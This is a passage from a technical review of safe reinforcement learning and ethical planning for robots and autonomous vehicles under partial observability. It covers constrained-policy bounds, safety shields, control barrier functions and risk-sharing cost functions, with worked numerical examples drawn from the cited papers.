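$$\pi^{k+1}(a \mid g) \propto \pi^k(a \mid g)\,\exp\!\big(\eta_1 Q^k(g,a)\big).$$

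Next it adjusts $\lambda$ by comparing the estimated cost with the budget $d^g$, and keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and $2/((1-\gamma)\xi^g)$. The step size $\eta_1$ controls how far the policy moves in each round.

Theorem 1 bounds the average result of the $K$ policies that the algorithm produces. Write $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, $e$ for the largest expected error of the estimates, and $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. With the step sizes that the theorem prescribes, the average violation in the real environment is at most

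$$[\delta(l) + d^g - d^o]_+ + 2e(1+\xi^g) + \frac{H(2H+\xi^g)\sqrt{2\ln|A|} + 2(H+d^g)}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Tightening the budget by $\delta(l)$ makes the first term zero. Better estimates shrink the second, and more rounds shrink the third. For any other choice of $d^g$, the margin is $\xi^g = d^g - d^o + \xi^o - \delta(l)$, which must be positive.

The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

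$$2\delta(l) + \frac{H}{\xi^g}\left([\delta(l) + d^o - d^g]_+ + 2e(1+\xi^g) + \frac{H(2H+\xi^g)\sqrt{2\ln|A|} + H + d^g}{\sqrt{K}}\right).$$

This bound is much weaker when the margin is small. With the 11-step window, a margin $\xi^o$ of 0.5 and the tightened budget, it allows the robot to lose 6.6 of a possible 10 units of reward, even with perfect estimates and unlimited rounds. The designers get a firm limit on average cost but very little assurance that the robot will do its job.

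With a fixed window length, imperfect estimates also create an error that more data can't remove. The data needed to reduce the rest of the error grows with roughly the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving that part takes about 16 times as many moves. This result assumes that the robot keeps exploring enough, which the algorithm doesn't ensure by itself.

### The gridworld test

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7 by 7 grid with a goal and several unsafe cells. The robot makes the intended move with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves in a random direction. Instead of its position, it observes one of five readings ("safe", "edge", "near-hazard", "unsafe" or "goal"), which is correct with probability 0.9 and otherwise random. Each step at the goal earns a reward of 1, and each step in an unsafe cell counts 1 against a budget of 0.692. The discount factor is 0.9.

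The table shows the results after 10,000 rounds with exact value estimates. The last two rows show reference policies from planners that were given the model. The first is approximate and uses the full belief, while the second is exact and uses the robot's true position.

| Memory | Reward | Expected cost | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only ($l = 0$) | 1.599 | 1.374 | 0.682 |
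| $l = 1$ | 1.885 | 1.233 | 0.541 |
| $l = 2$ | 2.750 | 1.023 | 0.331 |
| $l = 3$ | 3.175 | 0.991 | 0.299 |
| $l = 4$ | 3.329 | 0.929 | 0.237 |
| Full belief, known model | 3.426 | 0.684 | None |
| Full observation, known model | 4.162 | 0.692 | None |

Memory clearly helps, since the longest window doubles the reward and cuts the excess cost by about two thirds. But the robot still exceeds its cost budget by 34%, so its reward can't be compared directly with that of the policies that stayed within it. The reference policies show that even with an ideal memory, poor sensors leave the robot with about 18% less reward than it could earn if it saw its position.

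These runs don't test the theorem's guarantee, because Zaccaria and colleagues didn't tighten the budget, not knowing $\kappa$, and used more practical step sizes than the theorem prescribes. The measured margin for the window of length 3 was about 0.475. With the theorem's step sizes, the last term of the violation bound would still be 3.6 after 10,000 rounds, five times the budget. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 13 million rounds.

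In additional tests, tighter budgets reduced both the cost and the reward, as expected. The theorem's step sizes reduced violations further, but they made the policy updates hundreds to thousands of times smaller, and the reward improved much more slowly. Zaccaria and colleagues also replaced the exact values with estimates from sampled runs, which generally made the results worse. Even on a grid of 49 cells, 10,000 rounds with 64 runs of 100 steps each require 64 million moves, which would take a real robot about two years at one move per second.

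### A refusal the patient never repeats

Filter stability suits facts that change or that the robot can check again. A pedestrian who walks behind a van soon moves on, so an old sighting loses its value. But some ethically important facts stay true after the robot can no longer observe them. For example, a patient may tell the robot on admission that they don't want it to film them. The refusal still applies a week later, even though nothing in the room shows it and the patient doesn't repeat it.

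If two histories differ only in whether the patient refused, the robot is certain of opposite facts, so the distance between its beliefs is 1. Every later reading is equally likely in both cases, so the distance stays at 1 and $\kappa$ has to be zero. The error bound is then 200 for a window of any length. The Dobrushin test also fails, because $\delta(T)$ is zero when the fact never changes, and $2-\delta(O)$ can't fall below 1 when $\delta(O)$ is at most 1. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) describes guarantees for windows as seemingly "hopeless" without forgetting, since important information could lie arbitrarily far back.

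The T-maze, a standard test of memory, has the same structure. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a version in which the agent learns in the first cell whether the reward lies up or down, then must remember this until it reaches a junction. *Decision Titan* (2026) used a similar task with the clue six steps back and gave two models a window of five steps. The model with only the window failed, while the one with added long-term memory succeeded. More training couldn't have helped the first model, because the clue was no longer in its input when it had to choose.

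*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) replaces the window with running averages that give older observations exponentially smaller weights. These traces outperformed windows when the task needed a long memory. But if each step keeps 90% of the previous weight, only 12% of the refusal's original weight remains after 20 steps and almost nothing after 100. An LSTM that ran over the whole stay could learn to retain the refusal, but only if its training included delays that long, and none of these bounds would apply to it.

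Recording the refusal outside the learned memory is safer. An automaton for the rule "after a refusal, never film" moves to a "refused" state when the robot receives the label and stays there no matter how many steps pass. The clinic needs one such record for each patient, and a way to clear it when the patient leaves or changes their mind. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most research on memory has focused on keeping information, although agents also need to replace outdated information.

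If the robot misheard the patient and applied the wrong label, the error stays in the automaton's record. Asking again before filming would correct it and also let the robot observe the refusal more than once.

A hidden breach causes the same difficulty as the refusal. If the robot can't be sure of its labels, it may not know whether its automaton has entered the "breached" trap. The automaton can never leave that state, but the evidence that it entered can fall outside a memory window of any length.

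### What an average leaves open

Zaccaria and colleagues measure violation as

$$\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}\big[V_c^{\pi^k} - d^o\big]\right]_+,$$

where $V_c^{\pi^k}$ is the expected discounted cost of the policy in round $k$. Policies that stay under the budget offset those that exceed it. If half of them cost nothing and the other half cost twice the budget, the average violation is zero. The theorem gives no guarantee for the last policy, which is the one a clinic would normally install. To benefit from the bound, the clinic would have to pick one of the $K$ policies at random for each run, as the experiments do. One of those is the starting policy, which moves at random.

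Each expected cost is an average over runs, so with a budget of 0.692, one run in ten could have a cost of 6.92 if the others had none. Discounting also gives late breaches little weight. At a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that entered an unsafe cell at step 50 and stayed there forever would add only about 0.05 to its cost. For a rule that matters equally throughout a shift, the designers would have to count breaches without discounting over a fixed number of steps, which this theorem doesn't cover.

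The bound doesn't prevent breaches during training either. The multiplier starts at zero, so the first policy update ignores cost, and the penalty appears only after the robot's estimated cost has exceeded the budget. Those early breaches harm nobody in a simulator, but patients and staff would be exposed to them if the robot trained in a working clinic.

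## Blocking forbidden actions while the robot learns and moves

A robot that learns from penalties has to break a rule before it can learn from the penalty. A shield avoids this by removing dangerous actions before the robot chooses. Designers compute the shield in advance from a model of the building, and it removes every action after which the designers could no longer ensure the robot's safety. Neufeld's normative supervisor also removes actions, but it checks only the next move, so the Pac-Man agent it supervised could still enter positions where no good move was left.

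### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

Junges and colleagues build shields for reach-avoid specifications, which require the robot to enter a set of states AVOID with probability zero and a set REACH with probability one. For a single delivery in the clinic, AVOID could be the storage room and REACH the patient's room.

The robot keeps track of its belief support $B$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new support is

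$$B' = \{\, s' : O(s',a,o) > 0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

The robot lists every cell it could have reached from the cells it might have been in, then crosses out those that could not have produced the new reading.

A support is winning if some policy satisfies the specification from it. The exact probabilities in the belief don't matter. For a given policy, let $p_s$ be the probability that it ever enters AVOID from state $s$. From belief $b$, the probability of entering AVOID is then $\sum_s b(s)\,p_s$. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if $p_s = 0$ for every state in the support, in which case it is also zero for every other belief with the same support. A similar argument covers REACH, where the probability has to be one from every state in the support.

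The exact transition probabilities don't matter either, since an almost-sure guarantee depends only on which transitions are possible.

The winning supports together form the winning region $W$, and the shield allows the actions

$$\nu(B) = \{\, a : \text{every support that can follow } a \text{ from } B \text{ lies in } W \,\}.$$

After each move, the robot takes a reading, updates its support and looks up the allowed actions again. Any learning algorithm can then choose among them.

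Staying inside the winning region keeps the robot out of AVOID but doesn't ensure that it reaches its goal, because it could drive back and forth inside the region forever. Junges and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the goal with probability one if its policy is "fair", meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in any support that keeps recurring. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes. A robot that explores at random is fair, but a trained robot that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may not be.

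### Two cells that look alike

Suppose the robot starts in one of two cells, X or Y, which produce identical sensor readings. Moving left from X leads to the patient, but from Y it leads into the storage room. Moving up from X leads to a cell with a window, but from Y it leads to a cell without one. A hallway connects the two upper cells. For now, we assume the motors and sensors are perfect.

| Support | Is "left" allowed? | Useful allowed move |
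|---|---|---|
| X or Y | No | Up, to look for the window |
| Cell without a window | Not needed | Along the hallway to the window |
| Cell with a window | Not needed | Down, to X |
| X only | Yes | Left, to the patient |
| Y only | No | Up |

The robot gets the same reading at the start and when it returns to X from the window, but the shield allows "left" only after it returns. At the start, the shield would remove "left" even if the robot were 99.9% sure of being in X. The learning robot in an earlier example turned left in this situation because the average reward was positive.

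Imperfect sensors make the shield much stricter. Suppose a glass cabinet near the plain cell sometimes looks like a window. After a "window" reading, the robot could be in either upper cell, and after moving down it could be in either X or Y. Ten "window" readings in a row would make X almost certain, but the shield would still remove "left". It would allow "left" only after the robot gets at least one reading that can never occur on the dangerous side.

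### A slip that closes the route

The clinic robot's motors also slip. When it drives along a hallway past the open door of the storage room, it has a 5% chance of slipping inside, so the chance of at least one entry in 100 passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

An almost-sure shield forbids even the first pass, and would still forbid it if the chance were one in a million instead of 5%. If every route to the patients leads past the door, the robot may have no permitted route.

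In the simulated clinic, one route past the open door could remain, in which the robot drives straight at the opposite wall. It would stay in place nine times in ten and otherwise slip sideways along the hallway, never backwards into the room. The shield would allow this, and the robot would drift past the door after about 21 moves on average. However, a clinic is unlikely to want a robot that scrapes along its walls, and real wheels may not slip this way. The route would also disappear if a second forbidden room replaced that wall. Closing the door, as before, makes the ordinary route past it safe.

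### Accepting a small risk

When designers cannot rule out a violation, they can let the robot take a limited risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that allow this in Markov decision processes (MDPs). The method calculates how likely each critical decision is to lead to a violation, and the shield uses these probabilities to restrict the learning agent. In tests on Pac-Man and on service robots, the agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn.

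A shield can limit the risk of each action or of the whole run. If it accepts a 5% risk per pass, the clinic robot can drive past the door all day and will almost certainly end up in the storage room. Keeping the total risk over 100 passes at 5% would require a risk of only about 0.05% per pass, a hundredth of the actual risk of a pass. With a 5% limit on the whole run, the robot could drive past the door once.

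*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a similar choice. Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available, which always leaves the robot something to do but gives no overall guarantee, because even the safest action may be dangerous. A fixed limit for all actions gives a guarantee, but in some situations it blocks every action and leaves the robot stuck.

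*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) bounds the risk over a whole run, both during and after training, if the designers know the probabilities that affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces those known probabilities with ranges learned from samples and guards against the worst case within them. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model and adds risk to the state, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network estimates that risk. Its theory also concentrates on deterministic environments, which excludes a robot whose wheels slip. All three methods assume that the robot can observe its state.

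To handle noisy sensors, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no verdict on each action with a probability that the action is safe. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also allow for error in the estimated noise. They start with an ordinary shield, which assumes the robot knows its state, and use labelled sensor data to estimate a range for the probability of each reading in each state. The robot may take an action only if the ordinary shield would allow it with probability at least $\beta$ under every belief that fits those ranges.

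Their worked example has two states, which could be the cells X and Y. The robot's belief in X lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It then gets a reading that occurs with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in X and 0.2 to 0.4 in Y. The lowest possible new belief in X is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54,$$

and the highest is 0.87. With $\beta = 0.6$, the shield still removes "left". A shield that used only the middle of each range would put the belief at 0.73 and allow the move.

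At a chosen level of confidence in the sensor data, the theorem guarantees safety for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an action allowed by the ordinary shield keeps the robot in the safe set. Even with $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, the bound falls to 36% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100, so the guarantee is weak over a long shift.

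Scarbro and Mangal also tested the shields in simulation, with 200 runs per setting. One task was to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre line of a runway using a camera (16 states, 20 steps), and another was to cross a maze with only three possible readings (50 states, 25 steps). A run is stuck if the shield removes every action. For each shield, the table shows the threshold with the fewest failures.

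| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Single estimated belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | All beliefs within the ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Maze | Single estimated belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Maze | All beliefs within the ranges | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The almost-sure shield blocked the robot far more often. In the taxiing task, its winning region was empty, so it blocked almost every run from the first step. In the maze, it left 98–99% of runs stuck. The remaining 1–2% failed, presumably because Scarbro and Mangal computed that shield from point estimates, which can rule out readings that do occur. Better sensors helped more than any choice of shield. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the readings almost identified the state, and every shield completed 97–99% of runs safely.

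### Finding the winning region

A program that listed every belief support would soon run out of memory, so Junges and colleagues search for policies instead. They use a logic solver to find a simple policy that takes the robot safely to the goal from some group of states. The program adds the supports this policy covers to the winning region. Later policies can lead to one of these supports instead of all the way to the goal, because the robot already has a safe way to finish from there. The program repeats the search until the solver finds nothing new.

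This procedure can miss some winning supports, which makes the shield stricter but no less safe. In the tests where a slower, exhaustive method finished, both methods found the same region. The procedure took two seconds on a maze with 37 states and about 1.1 billion supports, and about 12 minutes on the largest patrol-avoidance task, which has 13,021 states.

### Learning with the shield on

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined these shields with five deep learning algorithms in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. In six grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states, agents had to cross mazes, manage fuel, collect rocks, and avoid or intercept other robots. Computing each shield took 2 to 167 seconds.

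The table shows the results for REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy after each complete episode. Each figure is an average over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and each could contain at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
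| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the rule in 63% of training episodes and still broke it after training. The theory predicts the zeros in the second row, since Carr and colleagues built the shields from the same transition graphs as the simulators. These results confirm that the software works but don't test what happens when the graph is wrong.

The shield also sped up learning, because episodes no longer ended in early crashes. In the maze, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it, so the learning algorithm received its first rewards much sooner. Giving the agent its belief support as an extra input, without a shield, helped less and did not prevent violations. One such agent rated moving south highest, at 784 against 733 for west, because south was better in most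 of the cells where it might have been, but it hit a trap and lost 1,000 points.

In other tasks, the shield helped little or even lowered the score. When the agent had to escape from a faster robot, random moves reached the exit in about 1% of runs without the shield and 8% with it, so rewards remained rare even with the shield. In the fuel task, the shield sent the rover back to recharge whenever bad luck could have stranded it, so the rover often needed several attempts to get through. In short episodes, an unshielded rover that risked running out of fuel scored better.

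Removing the shield gradually led to few violations, and Carr and colleagues suggest doing so when entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety. The clinic has good reason to leave the shield on for a rule that protects patients.

### Planning with the shield on

A robot that plans by simulating possible futures can use the same winning regions. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added them to POMCP, a Monte Carlo tree search that represents the belief by a set of sampled states called particles.

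In their example, a move takes the robot one cell forward with probability 0.8 and two cells forward with probability 0.2. The robot starts in cell 1 of a row with an obstacle in cell 5. After one move east, it could be in cell 2 or 3. A second move east could take it to cell 3, 4 or 5, so the shield removes that move.

The planner can check for forbidden actions only when choosing the robot's next real move, or it can also check every action in its simulated runs. Checking the simulated actions too is usually better, because otherwise the planner estimates the value of a safe move from simulated futures in which the robot later does something forbidden.

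Sheng and colleagues also split large models into parts, such as rooms, and computed a winning region for each. The next table shows three of their tasks with shields of this kind. It gives the average number of unsafe visits over ten runs without a shield. Both shielded planners made no unsafe visits.

| Task | States | Unsafe visits without shield | Return without shield | Return, next move checked | Return, every simulated move checked |
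|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rock collecting | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

Choosing a move in the rock task took 0.87 seconds without a shield and about 1.4 seconds with one. In the refuelling task, checking every simulated move cut the time from 1.54 to 0.62 seconds, because the planner no longer explored branches the shield had removed. Computing a single shield for the whole model did not finish within an hour for either task. Splitting the model makes the shield somewhat stricter, because the shield can miss a safe route that leaves a room and later returns to it.

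The particles weaken the guarantee because they can miss unlikely states. Sheng and colleagues, who used 10,000 particles at the start of a run, acknowledge that the planner could overlook unsafe states in this way. With that many particles, if the robot has a one in 10,000 chance of being in a dangerous cell, there is a 37% chance that no particle lies there and the shield's support omits the cell. Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the support exactly from the transition graph.

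### Combining smaller shields

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, applied the same idea to learning agents. They divided each task into overlapping parts and gave each part its own shield $\nu_i$, which uses only the portion $B_i$ of the support that lies in that part. The agent may take an action only if every shield allows it:

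$$\nu(B) = \bigcap_i \nu_i(B_i).$$

The table compares the computing times, with a limit of 100,000 seconds.

| Task | States | One shield | Combined shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Escape from a robot, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Interception, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

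The largest total size listed in the paper's table for the combined shields is 49,235 states, about five times the largest that a single shield could handle. This is less than the improvement of two orders of magnitude in environment size that the paper reports, although the table gives no total for one bigger task.

Agents with combined shields committed no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with no shield. After training, both shielded groups succeeded in 95% of runs. The violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are the same as those in the 2022 paper, even though that paper averaged over six tasks instead of four, so they may not come from a new experiment.

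The safety proof covers only avoidance. Suppose the robot could be in either of two rooms, and one room's shield allows only "left" while the other's allows only "right". A safe plan exists for each room, but no action satisfies both shields. A delivery robot can usually stop and call for help, provided that the model includes standing still as a safe action, but a machine that can't stop safely would have no good option.

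### What the designers have to get right

All these almost-sure guarantees depend on the transition graph, which records which moves are possible. For a rule that only forbids states, the graph must include every real transition but may also include extra ones. Carr and colleagues prove this in their 2022 paper, although the sentence introducing the theorem states the condition backwards. For a rule that also requires the robot to reach a goal, the graph must be exact, because otherwise the only route to the goal might use a transition that doesn't exist.

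One missing transition can invalidate the guarantee. If the designers leave out the slip from the hallway into the storage room, the shield assigns the pass zero risk, and the robot has a 99.4% chance of entering the room within 100 passes.

A missing transition can also corrupt the support long before the robot reaches any danger. Suppose the model of the grid used by Sheng and colleagues contains no overshoots. After one move east, the robot's support is cell 2 alone, and a second move to cell 3 looks safe. But with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, the real robot overshoots both times and hits the obstacle in cell 5. A reading exposes the error if the model rules it out in every cell of the predicted support. The updated support is then empty, and the robot should stop and ask for help.

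The shield also depends on correct labels and a correct list of possible readings. If staff move the storage room's contents to another room, the shield still blocks entry to the old one. If the designers overlook the glass cabinet in the two-cell example, a single false "window" reading can lead the robot to conclude that it is in X when it is in Y, and the shield then allows it to drive into the storage room.

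Finally, the robot has to start inside the winning region. If it starts without any information about its location, its support includes the storage room, and no action is safe from that support. Starting every shift at the charging station solves this. Staff who move the robot by hand would have to give it its new location or return it to the charger.

### Continuous motion

Real robots move continuously instead of jumping between cells. A control barrier function lets them filter their movements in a similar way. The designers describe the safe region by a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary, and define $B(x) = 1/h(x)$, which grows without limit as the robot approaches the boundary. Suppose the robot moves according to

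$$dx = \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dW,$$

where $u$ is the control and the last term is random disturbance. The control then has to satisfy

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}\!\left[\sigma^{T}\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial x^2}\sigma\right] \le \alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

The left side is the expected rate at which $B$ grows. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero at the boundary, so the robot may approach the boundary quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets near. If the robot knows its state and always satisfies the inequality, it stays in the safe region with probability one.

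Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, extended the method to robots that have only a belief about their state. They tested it on a quadrotor and could compute controls up to 1,000 times per second. That version limited the risk at each moment but not the total risk, which can build up over a flight.

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) bounds the risk over a whole run. The robot represents its belief by particles and sets aside roughly a share $\delta$ of them, the ones that have come closest to the unsafe area since the last measurement. It then looks for the control nearest to the planned one that satisfies the inequality for all the other particles. The robot stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least $1-\delta$, and through $M$ measurements with probability at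 least $(1-\delta)^M$.

For a total risk of 5% over 100 measurements, $\delta$ must be $1 - 0.95^{1/100}$, or about 0.05%, which requires at least 1,950 particles. The formula printed in the paper, which gives $1 - 0.05^{1/100}$ in this example, would guarantee a safe run with a probability of only 5% instead of 95%. The theorem also assumes that a suitable control always exists, that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, and that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. The method ran in real time on a physical robot that could locate itself only by bumping into walls.

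### Which ethical rules fit

A reach-avoid shield suits rules that a robot breaks by entering a recognisable state. The storage ban is the simplest case. The shield also suits rules about sequences of events, once the designers add the automaton's memory to the state. For the rule "after a refusal, never film", AVOID contains every state in which the patient has refused and the camera is on.

The "until" version of the waste rule works the same way. AVOID covers delivering or charging while the robot has hazardous waste to dispose of, and REACH is the front desk. If the sensor can miss hazardous waste, the shield makes the robot take every load to the desk, as any almost-sure limit would.

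A deadline for disposal doesn't work if the motors can slip, because the robot may always be late. The shield would therefore keep the robot away from the bin. The delivery cycle never ends, so it isn't a single reach-avoid task either, but the designers can treat each leg as one if it ends where the next can begin safely.

Rules that compare amounts need other methods, because a shield of this kind can't limit the average time that waste spends waiting, share delays fairly between wards, or choose the less serious of two breaches. It also can't guide a robot that is already in the storage room. For that contrary-to-duty case, the designers would need a second specification with the hallway as the goal. A shield can't enforce a duty to treat patients with respect until someone has decided which recognisable states count as disrespect.

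Harm caused by doing nothing is harder to handle. A parked robot satisfies every rule that only forbids actions, even while a patient waits for supplies. The designers could add "patient without supplies for an hour" to AVOID. But if driving carries a small risk of entering the storage room and parking leaves the patient waiting, every policy has some chance of reaching a forbidden state, so the winning region is empty. The designers must then decide how much of each risk to accept, using a probabilistic limit, a budget or a ranking.

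## Driving near people who may be hidden from view

A car forbidden to endanger anyone could never drive, so a planner has to accept some risk. Most research on ethical motion planning concerns driving, and much of it estimates the risk each manoeuvre poses to each person. The designers then decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. But a planner that counts only the risks to people it has detected assigns no risk to a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

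### Risk as probability times harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the risk to a person as the probability $p$ of a collision times the harm $H$ it would do to them. Harm runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes the person's velocity. Let $u$ be the speed of road user $A$ relative to road user $B$, which depends on both their speeds and the angle between their paths. If their masses are $m_A$ and $m_B$, the change for $A$ and the resulting harm are

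$$\Delta v_A = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}}}}.$$

In a collision, the lighter party's velocity changes more. If a 1,500 kg car runs into the back of a 90 kg cyclist while travelling 8 m/s faster, the cyclist's velocity changes by 7.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. Geisslinger and colleagues took the coefficients from US crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so that $H$ follows the probability of a serious injury. They deliberately left out personal characteristics such as age and gender.

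At each time step, their planner generates many candidate trajectories, calculates a penalty for each and follows the one with the lowest penalty. The planner doesn't learn how to drive, but a neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the uncertainty in those predictions determines $p$. A person's risk on a trajectory is the highest value of $pH$ at any moment along it, because adding up the values would count the same possible collision many times.

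### Dividing the risk

With $n$ road users and risks $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, the planner calculates

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|, \qquad J_M = \big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}.$$

The Bayes cost $J_B$ is the average risk, and the equality cost $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks. The maximin cost $J_M$ protects the worst-off because it depends only on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, reduces the influence of the maximin cost.

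*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) illustrates the choice with a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the truck puts more risk on the car's passenger, and moving towards the cyclist puts more on the cyclist. The numbers below are invented so that the total risk is the same in both cases.

| Position | Person | Chance of collision | Harm | Risk |
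|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the truck | Passenger | 0.12% | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| Near the truck | Cyclist | 0.06% | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Near the cyclist | Passenger | 0.04% | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Near the cyclist | Cyclist | 0.10% | 0.50 | 0.0005 |

The total is 0.0006 in both positions, so the Bayes cost is 0.0003 either way. The equality cost is 0 near the truck and 0.0004 near the cyclist, which favours the position near the truck. A planner that minimised only its passenger's risk would move towards the cyclist. The maximin cost is the same in both positions because the worst possible harm is 0.5 in each. The car has to slow down to make a collision with the cyclist less harmful, because moving sideways only makes it less likely.

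The equality cost can also lead to a choice that is worse for everyone. Suppose the position near the truck carried a risk of 0.0006 for each person. Both people would then be safer if the car drove near the cyclist. But with equal weights, the Bayes and equality costs add up to 0.0006 near the truck and 0.0007 near the cyclist, so the planner would still choose the position near the truck. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

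The maximin cost is also much larger than the others. For a harm of 0.5 and a risk of 0.0003, $\gamma$ would have to be about 12 to bring the two costs to a similar size. At $\gamma = 1$, a 1% reduction in the worst possible harm would count for more than eliminating all the risk in the table.

Geisslinger and colleagues add a threshold, the maximum acceptable risk $R_{\max}$. If it were 0.0004 in the example, the planner would rule out the position near the cyclist. In their illustration, the car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the threshold. The threshold is not a hard limit, because if every trajectory exceeds it, the planner ignores speed and comfort and minimises the risk costs. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the threshold's value and the weights to public debate.

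The planner also discounts the risk to people who create danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Each person has a degree of responsibility $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the total is

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B\sum_i r_i R_i.$$

The published formula repeats $J_B$ in the last term, but the accompanying text describes the version given here. A more serious slip is that $J_B$ divides each risk by $n$, while the discount does not. With four road users, the planner counts a quarter of each person's risk and then subtracts $r_i$ times the full risk, so these two terms would reward it for increasing the risk to anyone with $r_i$ above 0.25. Geisslinger and colleagues say the shared weight $w_B$ prevents this, which would be true if the discount were also divided by $n$.

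The test ran three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios: the ethical planner with equal weights, a selfish planner, and a standard one that ignored risk. The responsibility discount was left out because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner put about as much risk on its own car as the selfish planner did, and much less on other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

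In the accidents that occurred in the simulations, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and errors in the risk model. The evidence that pedestrians and cyclists benefit therefore comes mainly from the risk estimates that the planner was minimising.

### Why trolley problems are a poor guide

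Public debate about driverless cars has often centred on the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between letting a runaway trolley kill five people and diverting it so that it kills one. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two well-known criticisms from 2016. Nyholm and Smids argued that real outcomes are uncertain and that driving is a continuous process, not a sudden choice between two known results. Lin argued that everyday design decisions, such as how far to stay behind another vehicle or how to pass a cyclist, matter more than rare dilemmas because they affect everyone's risk.

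de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, took the dilemma approach. Their car plans with an MDP and applies ethical rules only when every available action would cause a collision. In their simulation, two pedestrians suddenly step into the road, and the car swerves into the opposite lane and meets an oncoming vehicle. A utilitarian rule then minimises the total expected harm, while an egalitarian rule also penalises large differences between people.

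Their third rule, based on John Rawls's contract theory, avoids levelling down. It starts from the action with the most equal expected harms, then looks for one that reduces the largest harm without increasing anyone else's. In the truck example, it would start from the equal risks of 0.0006 and move to the position near the cyclist, where both people are safer.

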